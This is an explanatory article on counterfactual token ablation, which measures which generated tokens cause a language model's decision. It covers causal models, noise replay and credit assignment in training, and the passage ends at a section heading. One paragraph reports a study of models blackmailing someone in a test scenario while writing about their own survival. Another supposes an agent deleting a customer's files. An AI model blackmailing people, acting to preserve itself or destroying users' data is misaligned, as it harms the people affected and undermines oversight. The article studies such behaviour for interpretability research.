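# Counterfactual token ablation: measuring which generated tokens cause a language model's decision

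## What token ablation is and how a score is computed

Counterfactual token ablation tests which parts of a language model's own writing led to its answer. A researcher changes one small piece of a text the model has produced, runs the model again and measures how much the answer shifts. A large shift counts as evidence that the answer depended on that piece. The method belongs to interpretability research, which tries to explain why AI systems produce their outputs, and some researchers now also use it in training.

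### How a language model writes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". In practice, models work with tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words.

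To produce text, the model uses these probabilities to select the next token. Sampling draws the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Either way, the model appends the selected token to the text and computes the next set of probabilities from the longer version. In the textbook example, the most probable next word after "all" is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

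The model's output therefore becomes its input. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this removes the clear line between inputs and outputs that older explanation methods relied on. A token the model has written is an input to every later prediction, just as the user's question is, and a researcher can edit it just as easily.

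Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The trace is all the text a model generates before its decision, which may be a final answer, a choice among options or an agent's action. Traces can be long. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems that averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

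The decision distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all its possible decisions. For example, Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentiment of a sentence by giving the model the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. When the model still has text to write before it decides, a researcher cannot read the distribution directly but can estimate it from repeated runs.

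### The recipe

An importance score takes four steps.

1. Choose a token in the trace.
2. Change it. The researcher can delete the token, mask it with a placeholder that carries no content, or put another token in its place. "Ablation" covers all of these.
3. Obtain the decision again. In fixed-text ablation, every later token of the trace stays as the model first wrote it, and the researcher reads the decision afresh at the end. In regeneration, the researcher discards the later text and lets the model write on from the changed token.
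4. Measure the difference between the decision distribution with the original token and the one with the changed token. That difference is the token's importance score.

The simplest measure is the drop in the probability of the original decision. Many papers instead use KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. "Counterfactual" refers to the comparison between what the model did and what it would have done with a different token in that place.

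Researchers usually score tokens by leave-one-out, changing one token at a time and keeping all the others. Fixed-text ablation needs one extra run of the model per token, so a 4,200-token trace needs 4,200 extra runs. Regeneration needs many rollouts (sampled continuations from a given point to a decision) for each change. Bogdan and colleagues used 100 rollouts at each position, and worked with whole sentences rather than tokens.

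### Which "12" produced 17?

A small example shows what we can and cannot conclude from a score. A user asks for the cost of 3 pens at 4 pounds each and a 5-pound notebook. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12. So the pens cost 12. Adding 5 gives", and its decision is the next number, 17. Suppose "12" is a single token and a researcher tries four edits, with the made-up results below.

| Edit | Text the model continues from | Probability of 17 | Drop |
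|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 4 = 12. So the pens cost 12. Adding 5 gives | 0.97 | – |
| Blank the first "12", keep the rest | 3 × 4 = __. So the pens cost 12. Adding 5 gives | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Blank the second "12", keep the rest | 3 × 4 = 12. So the pens cost __. Adding 5 gives | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Change the second "12" to 13, keep the rest | 3 × 4 = 12. So the pens cost 13. Adding 5 gives | 0.25 | 0.72 |
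| Change the first "12" to 13, regenerate the rest | 3 × 4 = 13 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Blanking either "12" hardly changes the answer, because the other copy is still in the text and the model could also work out 3 × 4 from the question. Replacing a "12" with "13" shows an effect that blanking misses. Replacing the second "12" puts a wrong price just before the addition, and the model mostly answers 18. Replacing the first also changes the answer in most rollouts if the model is free to continue from there, because it copies the wrong product into its next sentence and adds 5. In the remaining rollouts, it corrects the multiplication and still answers 17.

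So which "12" produced 17 depends on whether we mean a direct or a total effect. A token has a direct effect if the answer depends on it when the rest of the trace is held fixed. It has a total effect if the model would have reached a different answer after writing something else at that point, including through any changes in the later text. The first "12" scores close to zero for direct effect and high for total effect.

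Real traces show a similar split. Bogdan and colleagues first stopped the model before and after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and compared the answers. Sentences that carry out calculations had the largest effect. They then had the model continue from either the original sentence or a substitute with a different meaning. With this method, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step scored highest. Their explanation is that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already determined by the plan that led to it, in which case regeneration attributes the effect to the plan.

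Researchers also disagree about whether to study a single trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that because a model samples its text, a causal claim needs evidence from the distribution of traces it could produce. Wei and colleagues defend the single-trace approach. A user sees one trace and may want that one explained, which takes far less compute because the model doesn't have to generate new text. Both positions seem reasonable, since they answer different questions, but a score is hard to interpret unless its author states which question it answers.

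### Why uncertainty and attention are not enough

Token entropy can be calculated from probabilities the model already produces, but it can rank a stylistic token far above one that carries a calculation. It measures how evenly the model spread its probabilities just before it picked a token. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all the tokens that could have come next. In the pens trace, the model might have opened its second sentence with "So" at 0.4, "The" at 0.3 or "Therefore" at 0.3. The entropy would be about 1.09 (with natural logarithms), although the choice doesn't affect the answer. After "3 × 4 =", where the next token carries the calculation, the model might give "12" a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01, for an entropy of only about 0.06.

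Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. They argue that entropy reflects uncertainty, and an uncertain token can have little influence on the outcome. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys experiments on what entropy does track and finds no consensus. In one experiment, on 50 test samples, removing up to 80% of the low-entropy steps left accuracy unchanged, while removing high-entropy steps seriously reduced it. In another, discarding high-entropy tokens improved accuracy.

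Attention weights are the other candidate for measuring a token's importance. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads combine information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a numerical weight. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different sets of weights could yield equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers, observed how the predictions responded, and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

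Attention can still be useful. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that simple averages over all heads could be quite inaccurate, but some heads were much more informative than others. They used the results of actual ablations to learn how much weight to give each head. The resulting estimates matched those of methods that run many ablations for every new example, with far less computation. But the method still relied on ablations, because attention weights and entropy values describe only the run that took place. Testing what the decision would have been without a token requires a changed run.

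### From grey squares to generated tokens

The idea of covering part of an input and measuring how the output changes comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability a classifier gave the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top label. The region that part of a network responds to most strongly isn't always the one that most affects the network's decision. In a photograph of a car with text on it, the part of the network they were monitoring responded most strongly to the text, but the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel.

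Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the method to language. They erased one word at a time from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "bonehead", in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". They also trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal would flip the classifier's decision, because words sometimes matter only in combination.

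In these studies, the tested material came from outside the model. The same is true of prompt ablation, which researchers still use. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) removed single tokens from questions to gpt-5.2, and for several tokens accuracy collapsed completely. A generated token is different because the model produced it from earlier text and might have produced something else, and because later text may depend on it.

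The shift to generated text came with a worry that a model's written reasoning might have little to do with how it reaches its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut it short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded it, or replaced all of it with dots. On three of the easier science tasks, the answers with full and truncated reasoning differed less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra problems, they differed more than 60% of the time. How much the model relied on its reasoning thus depended on the task. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) still uses the test with dots, counting reasoning as faithful if replacing it with a single "..." changes the answer.

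Those edits covered whole sentences or more. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) instead swapped single tokens for likely alternatives and let the model, mainly GPT-3.5, continue from there. For example, a model asked for the British head of state will tend to answer Queen Elizabeth if it has just written "The current year is 2021", and King Charles if it has written 2024. More surprisingly, they found that punctuation marks and choices such as "that" or "who" could also shift the outcome. *Forking Fast* (2026) estimates the same shifts from fewer samples. In 2026, Li, Kang and colleagues applied fixed-text masking to every token of a generated solution. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) did the same for short spans such as "23 + 45 = 68" in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, and traced their method back through word erasure to the grey square.

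### What researchers use the scores for

One use is to explain a decision. Macar and colleagues had a small open model read résumés for an IT job and decide whether to offer an interview. They measured how the chance of an interview changed after each sentence of the model's reasoning. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified greatly reduced that chance, and remarks about skills irrelevant to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too.

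Ablation can also test whether a reason the model states affects its decision. Macar and colleagues examined traces from four models in a test scenario where the model blackmails someone. Some traces contain sentences about the model's own survival that read like a motive. When the researchers removed these sentences and kept their content from returning later in the trace, the distribution of outcomes barely changed (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that formed the plan had a larger effect. This is evidence against the stated motive being a cause of the blackmail, but the test can't detect a tendency that never appears in the text.

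The third use is in training. Common reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models reward or penalise a whole solution and spread the credit evenly, so "Let me think" gets as much credit as the calculation that settled the answer. Importance scores offer a way to give more credit to the parts that mattered more. Li, Kang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and reported an average benchmark score of 51.3 with even credit, 52.5 with credit weighted by entropy and 53.7 with credit weighted by masking scores. Khandoga and colleagues gained 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points on grade-school problems across three small models, although with three runs per setting the final difference was statistically significant for only one model. Their control is stronger evidence than the gain, because all three models ended up below the even-credit baseline when the weights were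 reversed so that the least important spans received the most credit. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) assigns credit to whole reasoning steps, according to how an intervention on each step changes the model's confidence in its answer.

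## The causal model of text generation that the scores assume

An importance score measures a token's effect only if the two runs differ in nothing but that token and its consequences. This condition is hard to meet in medicine and economics, where many causes are unobserved. It is easier to meet in text generation because software carries out every step, and a researcher with access to the model can stop it at any token, make a change and resume.

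### Three equations per token

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and an independent noise term. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) independently put language models into this form. In simplified notation, S₀ is the prompt and Sᵢ is the text after the model has added i tokens. Three equations describe how the model adds each token.

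- Dᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁). The network turns the text so far into a probability for every token it could write next. Chance plays no part in this step.
- Tᵢ = g(Dᵢ, Uᵢ). A piece of software called the sampler picks one token, using those probabilities and a fresh piece of random noise, Uᵢ.
- Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + Tᵢ. The token joins the end of the text.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the text. The same equations cover common settings, including temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less even, and rules that limit the draw to the most likely tokens.

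In the causal graph of text generation, each step has an arrow from the text so far to the next-token distribution, and arrows from the distribution and the noise to the token. The old text and the new token both have arrows to the longer text, which the next step starts from. No arrow points to the noise, and each step's noise points only to that step's token. Earlier events can therefore influence the next token only through the text.

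Once the model has written the first "12" in the pens example, every later step receives that token but no record of the noise that selected it. Models store internal results for earlier tokens to save computation, but those results are functions of the text, so they don't add a new cause.

### Setting a token and observing it

Causal inference distinguishes observing that a variable T has the value t from setting T to t. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework both groups use, writes the second as do(T = t). The two can lead to very different predictions. For example, rain is more likely when people are carrying umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make rain more likely.

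For a generated token, the forecasts agree as long as the complete preceding text is given:

P(Y | Sᵢ₋₁ = s, Tᵢ = t) = P(Y | Sᵢ₋₁ = s, do(Tᵢ = t))

Let Y be the decision, and suppose the model has written s. Whether the model then draws t or a researcher types it, the model continues from the same text, s followed by t. Observing the draw also reveals that the noise Uᵢ had one of the values that select t. But Uᵢ can affect the later text only through the token, and it is independent of the noise at later steps, so this extra information doesn't help predict Y.

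This equality is an identification result, meaning that it expresses a causal quantity in terms of things a researcher can observe. It lets a researcher change a token in a trace, run the model and treat the outcome as what would have followed if the model had chosen that token itself. The equality holds only if the model had some chance of writing the new token. Otherwise there is no unedited run with that token to compare with, and the outcome also reflects whatever the model infers from how strange the edit is.

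The equality fails when the earlier text differs between the runs. Suppose we want to know whether the token "Wait" helps a model solve problems, so we compare solutions that contain it with solutions that don't. Suppose also that half of all solutions have a mistake in their early steps.

| Earlier text | How often "Wait" comes next | Accuracy after "Wait" | Accuracy after another token |
|---|---|---|---|
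| Contains a slip | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| No slip | 10% | 95% | 95% |

"Wait" raises accuracy by 40 points after a slip and makes no difference otherwise. Inserting it in every solution would give an accuracy of 77.5%, against 57.5% if we always blocked it. But if we pool the runs, solutions with "Wait" are right 64% of the time and solutions without it 81% of the time, so the token appears to do harm. The pooled comparison has the wrong sign because the earlier text is a confounder: a slip there causes both the "Wait" and the errors.

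Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, produced this kind of confounding on purpose. They had language models fill in the variables of an imaginary study one after another, then used the results to test statistical methods for estimating causal effects. In a small demonstration, GPT-2 chose whether a person went to the gym or ran outside, then said whether their marathon time would improve. When a sentence about the weather came first and influenced both answers, controlling for the weather weakened the correlation between them. When the weather came last and depended on both answers, controlling for it strengthened the correlation. Similarly, keeping only rollouts that contain a particular later phrase can create an association between a token and the decision that editing the token would not reproduce.

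### When the text is not the whole state

The identification result requires the complete text that the model received, which is sometimes more than a researcher has.

Hidden reasoning is the most serious case. Some AI services show only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so the hidden text can be a common cause of a visible token and the decision. Suppose the model works out in hidden text that the pens and notebook cost 17 pounds, then writes a short visible explanation containing "12". Across many runs, "12" would correlate almost perfectly with the answer 17, yet changing "12" might not change the answer. Holding the visible text fixed doesn't remove the problem, because the hidden text can still differ. Sending the edited explanation back to the service reproduces the original run only if the same hidden reasoning is sent with it.

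In long tasks, the software around a model may drop old text or replace it with a summary, because the model can take in only a limited amount. The equations still hold for the input the model received at each step, but the complete conversation log no longer matches that input. If a researcher feeds in the whole log, the model may react to a token that was not in its input when it made the original decision. That token had no direct effect on the decision, though it may have had a large total effect through text written while it was still in the input.

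When a model uses tools, some causes of the text it generates lie outside that text. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) represents an agent and its environment in one structural causal model. The agent's tokens have their own noise, the environment turns the agent's actions into an output, and the agent then writes a report based on the request, the actions and that output. The environment may also have its own noise, for example when a search engine returns different results on different days.

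Hidden state in the environment doesn't confound the choice of a token, because the model sees the environment only through the text. But the text alone isn't enough to rerun the episode. Suppose an agent deleted a file and a researcher changes "delete" to "copy" in the log. The file is still gone, so the rollouts start from a state that the edited command could not have produced. To test the total effect fairly, the researcher has to restore the environment to its state before the command and run the edited command. Fixed-text ablation has a related problem, because it keeps the tool's reply, "1 file deleted", after a command to copy.

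### Direct effect, total effect and this very run

The causal model gives exact formulas for the direct and total effects in the pens example. It also raises a third question, which is about a single run. Let a be the text before the token, t the token, r the later text as the model first wrote it, and t′ the replacement token.

- The direct effect is the difference between P(Y | a, t, r) and P(Y | a, t′, r).
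- The total effect is the difference between P(Y | a, t) and P(Y | a, t′). Each of these averages over all the continuations the model might write: P(Y | a, t′) = Σ P(r′ | a, t′) P(Y | a, t′, r′), where the sum runs over every possible later text r′.
- The same-run counterfactual is the decision this particular run would have reached from a followed by t′, if every later draw had used the same noise as before.

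Fixed-text ablation estimates a token's direct effect, and regeneration estimates its total effect. Estimating the total effect requires rollouts from the original token as well as the edited one, because comparing the edited rollouts with the single decision from the first run would mix the token's effect with random variation from sampling.

The distinction comes from mediation analysis, which separates the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied it to whole reasoning texts. They took a question such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, had GPT-4 alter it (Vulcan became Neptune), and generated reasoning for both versions. They measured the question's direct effect by giving the model the altered question with the original reasoning, and its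 indirect effect by giving the model the original question with the reasoning generated for the altered one.

On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points in the first test and 40 in the second, so the reasoning had more influence than the question. On grade-school mathematics, the question had more influence, with falls of 30 and 21 points. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same design applies to token ablation, where the treatment is a single token and the intermediate variable is the text that follows it.

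A token's direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through any change in the later tokens. It can still pass through the activations at those tokens' positions. Activations are internal values that a transformer computes at every position, using information from earlier positions. If we change the first "12" to "13" and keep "So the pens cost 12", the later words stay the same but their activations change. The activations at the second "12" may reflect the mismatch and influence those at later positions. All of this counts towards the direct effect. Tracing the route inside the network requires other methods, which edit the activations.

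The direct effect and the effect through later text also don't have to add up to the total effect. Suppose a model answers 17 as long as at least one correct "12" remains in the trace. Changing only the first copy, or only the later text, leaves the answer at 17. Changing the first copy and regenerating the later text removes every correct "12", and the answer becomes 18. Both separate effects are therefore zero, although the total effect is as large as it can be.

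Chatzi and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in one experiment. Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, generated records for 114 fictional people, listing age, sex, race, occupation, income and other attributes in a set order. The researchers switched each person's sex. To measure the direct effect on income, they kept all the other attributes before income unchanged. To measure the total effect, they let the model rewrite the attributes between sex and income, such as marital status and occupation.

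In both tests, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The total effect varied more from person to person. The men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing medians across the generated people would have missed the effect that editing one record at a time revealed.

### Replaying the noise

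The same-run counterfactual is the most natural question to ask after an incident. If an agent deleted a customer's files, we may want to know whether it would have done so on that occasion without a certain word in its plan. Average behaviour over new runs doesn't quite answer that. Ravfogel and colleagues explain the difference using Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning, which are association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if we change something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a case we already observed). Direct and total effects, as defined above, belong to the intervention level.

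To replay a run, we need to know how the sampler turns noise into a token. Both groups use the Gumbel-max method. For each token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes g = −log(−log u), which follows the Gumbel distribution. It adds g to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum.

The token with the highest sum is also the one with the smallest value of (−log u)/p, where p is its probability. We can picture this as a race in which that value is the token's finishing time and p is its speed. Likely tokens tend to finish early, but any token can win if its u is high enough, and each token wins with probability exactly p. In a counterfactual run, every token keeps its u and only the speeds change.

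Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced for simulated medical decisions. Suppose the sampler drew token i, and an edit changes the probabilities from p to p′. Another token j can take its place only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

That is, j's probability must have risen relative to i's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, and draws "A". If an edit raises "A" to 0.7 and lowers "B" to 0.3, a stable sampler must draw "A" again. A new independent draw would give "B" 30% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the edit.

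One of the two ways to get the noise is to store it while the model writes, as Chatzi and colleagues do. Saving a number for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so they save the state of the random number generator at each step and recompute the noise when they need it. Reusing the original random seed isn't enough, because the edited run starts from a different point in the text, so its draws wouldn't match the original draws at the same positions. With stored noise, each edit has only one possible outcome, provided the computer's arithmetic also repeats exactly.

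Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the finished text, so their method works even if nobody recorded the noise during generation. At each position, they know the model's probabilities and which token was chosen. They draw the chosen token's score from the distribution of the highest score, then draw scores for all the other tokens, each constrained to be lower. Subtracting the log-probabilities from these scores leaves a set of noise values that could have produced the text. If the edited run is longer than the original, the extra steps use fresh noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so this method gives a distribution of possible outcomes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to rewrite student work, changing the target score in the prompt and replaying the noise so that the new text stays close to the old one.

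Text replayed with the same noise can still diverge from the original, because changing one token can shift every later distribution. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a magic island and loses everything, then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original within a few words. With the same noise, it matched for several lines before diverging, and it ended happily, with the captain reunited with her lost love. The researchers then edited single tokens in answers to 2,000 user questions. For both models they tested, the same-noise versions stayed closer to the originals than the fresh-noise versions did.

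### Different samplers give different counterfactuals

One weakness of the same-run counterfactual, which the direct and total effects don't share, is that it can differ between samplers that behave identically in every ordinary test.

Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the model drew B. An edit earlier in the text changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Would the model still have written B?

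One common sampler, the inverse-CDF method (CDF stands for cumulative distribution function), lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and gives each a stretch as long as its probability. It draws one random number and picks the token where the number lands. With the tokens in the order A, B, C, token B covers 0.4 to 0.7 before the edit, so the number must lie in that stretch if the model drew B. After the edit, A covers everything up to 0.6 and B runs from 0.6 to 0.9. The model writes B again only if the number lies between 0.6 and 0.7, a third of B's original stretch, so the probability of keeping B is 1/3.

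Gumbel-max gives a different answer. B has a speed of 0.3 in both races. To win both, it has to beat A at A's faster speed of 0.6 and C at C's faster speed of 0.3, which happens with probability 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.25. B wins the original race with probability 0.3, so the probability that it wins the second race given that it won the first is 0.25 / 0.3 = 5/6.

| Sampler | A instead | B again | C instead |
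|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-CDF, order A, B, C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Inverse-CDF, order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Fresh draw, ignoring the old noise | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All of these produce A, B and C at the right rates both before and after the edit. We couldn't determine which one is in use from any amount of sampled text, so the counterfactual is not identifiable from the model's probabilities. Listing the tokens in a different order changes the answer from 1/3 to 1.

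Counterfactual stability rules out some odd results but doesn't determine which method to use. For example, it rules out a case Oberst and Sontag constructed, in which an edit lowers the probability of an outcome and the inverse-CDF method then switches to that outcome. But for the probabilities in the table, all three methods that reuse the noise are stable. They never replace B with C, which became less likely, and stability allows them to replace B with A, which became more likely.

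Ravfogel and colleagues offer a further argument for Gumbel-max. If each option gets a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution, and the highest total wins, then with three or more options only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. This model of choice goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. The argument depends on whether Thurstone's assumption suits a language model, and the researchers say their choice rests mainly on precedent.

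In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) rejects the premise that there is noise to replay. If sampling is truly random, the original draw gives no information about what the model would have drawn from a different text. An edit changes the conditions for every later token, so the counterfactual distribution is the ordinary distribution for the edited text, as in the last row of the table, and can be estimated by running the model again on that text. On this view, the same-run question reduces to the question about total effects.

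Real computers use deterministic generators that only imitate randomness, so the question has a literal answer. Beckers argues that this answer can depend on irrelevant details, such as the time of day the program started. He also argues that preferring outcomes close to the original is unhelpful in explanations, because it makes small changes with large consequences harder to find.

His first argument is convincing for claims about what a model would have done in general. The second is weaker. In the example above, a fresh draw differs from the original token 64% of the time, averaged over the tokens the model might have drawn first, and most of those differences are due to chance. Replaying Gumbel noise changes the token 25% of the time, much closer to the 20 percentage points of probability that moved. Over many original runs from the same point, replay gives the same decision distribution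 as regeneration with fresh noise, whichever sampler we use. But the share of individual runs that switch depends on the sampler, so we need to name the sampler when making a claim about one run. Under greedy decoding there is no noise, so the same-run counterfactual and the total effect are the same.

### When the same token means something else

Replaying noise token by token can also favour the same token when its meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. The noise that favoured the token "2" now favours a reckless act, although the original choice was cautious. If the second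 menu is longer than the first, the extra options have no original noise to replay.

Their alternative adds a variable for what the action means, such as cautious or courageous, and reasons about that. The method has three steps.

1. Work out which noise in the meaning variable fits the meaning observed in the original run.
2. Use that noise to find the likely meaning of the action in the new situation.
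3. Sample actions in the new situation, giving more weight to those that carry that meaning.

The categories can come from an expert or from a second language model that groups the outputs. The method needs only samples from the model being studied, so it works without access to that model's internals.

In one test, the researchers altered GPT-2 XL's activations to shift the text from male to female subjects without changing their professions, then had the model complete 250 short biographies. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with the abstract method. In another test, they replaced the last token of a Reddit comment and let the model continue. With token-level replay, the main emotion of the continuation changed in 32% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 37% for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 2% and 5% with the abstract method.

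These gaps arise partly because the method conditions on the same categories that the test checks. When a second language model chose the categories for the Reddit comments, the rates for the abstract method rose to 27% and 41%, against 54% and 67% for token-level replay. A more independent check compared how similar the counterfactual texts were to one another, and the abstract method did better in 72 to 82% of cases. The outcome still depends on the categories, so a researcher who sorts actions by courage can get different counterfactuals from the same run than one who sorts them by honesty.

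For token ablation, the objection matters most when the decision is free text. If an edit to the trace doesn't change the question or its answer options, "2" means the same thing before and after, and the bear-and-lion problem doesn't arise. But an agent can carry out the same action in many different words, and a same-run comparison of the words alone would count a harmless rephrasing as a change of decision.

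## Masking a token while the later text stays fixed

Li and colleagues mask tokens during training with OAR-P, a form of fixed-text ablation. OAR stands for "outcome-grounded advantage reshaping" and P for perturbation. In reinforcement learning, the advantage is the credit or blame that a piece of output receives.

### One padding token at a time

OAR-P takes a prompt and a finished solution, and scores the token at position t in four steps.

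1. Run the model on the prompt and the whole solution, and record its probabilities for the answer. Call this distribution P. A fixed rule finds the answer in the text, for example by looking for a pair of tags around it.
2. Replace token t with a padding token, a symbol that software normally uses to fill unused space. Every other token stays as the model wrote it.
3. Run the model on the changed text and record the new answer distribution, P⁽ᵗ⁾. The model generates no new text.
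4. Compute the KL divergence between the two:

Iₜ = KL(P ‖ P⁽ᵗ⁾) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / P⁽ᵗ⁾(v)]

The sum runs over every possible answer token v. A score of zero means that the mask left the distribution unchanged. Li and colleagues then rescale the scores within each solution:

Īₜ = log(1 + Iₜ)

Îₜ = (Īₜ − min Ī) / (max Ī − min Ī + ε)

The logarithm shrinks very large scores so that one token's score isn't far larger than the rest. The second line, called min-max normalisation, puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

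The table applies this to the pens example. All the results are made up. Those for the two "12"s are repeated from before, and the other two rows are new. To keep the sums short, we count only two possible decisions, 17 and anything else.

| Masked token | Probability of 17 | KL divergence | After the logarithm | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First "12" | 0.96 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.004 |
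| Second "12" | 0.93 | 0.0154 | 0.0153 | 0.05 |
| "5" in "Adding 5" | 0.60 | 0.388 | 0.328 | 1 |

Normalised scores rank the tokens within one trace but don't measure the size of their effects. The top token scores about 1 even in a trace where no single mask changes the answer much, so we can't compare normalised scores between traces.

During training, each token's score determines its share of the solution's credit. Tokens that score below a threshold get less than an equal share, and those with the lowest score get none. In the main experiments, 60% of tokens were above the threshold and got up to three times an equal share. A final rescaling keeps the total credit the same as in ordinary training.

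Masking each token requires a separate run of the model. Li and colleagues timed the step that updates the model, per generated token. With OAR-P, this step took 4.2 times as long as in ordinary training when the software processed the masked copies in batches, and 18.7 times as long when it processed them one after another. A whole training run slows down by less, because it also includes the time the model spends writing the solutions, which masking doesn't change.

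### What the gradient version gives up

OAR-G, the gradient version, reduces the computation to 1.4 times that of ordinary training by scoring all tokens in a single backward pass. A backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find how strongly each number inside the network affects the result.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. OAR-G adds a little random noise to the embeddings of all the reasoning tokens at once and computes the KL divergence J between the clean and noisy answer distributions. A backward pass then gives each token's gradient gₜ, the rate at which J changes with the token's embedding eₜ. The token's score is |gₜ · eₜ|, the absolute value of the dot product of its gradient and embedding.

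The noise is necessary because without it the two distributions would be identical. Their KL divergence would then be zero, its lowest possible value, and at a minimum every gradient is zero too. With a small amount of noise ε, and the clean distribution as a fixed reference, standard calculus gives

J ≈ ½ εᵀFε and gₜ ≈ Σₛ Fₜₛ εₛ

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the answer distribution is to the embeddings. The second expression contains the noise at every position s. A token's score therefore depends partly on the noise added to other tokens and on which random numbers came up, whereas OAR-P changes one token and leaves the others alone.

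A gradient also describes only very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. Replacing "12" with "13" changes the answer in the pens example, but slightly changing the embedding of "12" may leave the model treating it as a 12, in which case the gradient is close to zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the size of the change, wherever the log-probability curves between the original and the masked text.

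Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, compared integrated gradients, a more careful gradient method, with real ablations. The method combines gradients from 16 points along the path from no change to the full change. They tested it on edits to a model's activations, removing one edit at a time, so the result applies only loosely to token masking. The median rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for another. Half of the ten positions they tested in each text were those with the highest estimates, which probably makes the agreement look better than it would across all positions.

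*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) measures how much a fixed response's log-probability changes when the context tokens to be explained are masked. It then divides this change among the tokens by working backwards through the network with secant slopes. A secant is the straight line between the start and end of a change, so its slope reflects the full effect of the mask, unlike the slope at a single point. Each token's score has a sign, which shows whether the token supported or opposed the response. KL divergence and the absolute value in OAR-G both lose that information.

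### Masking whole calculations

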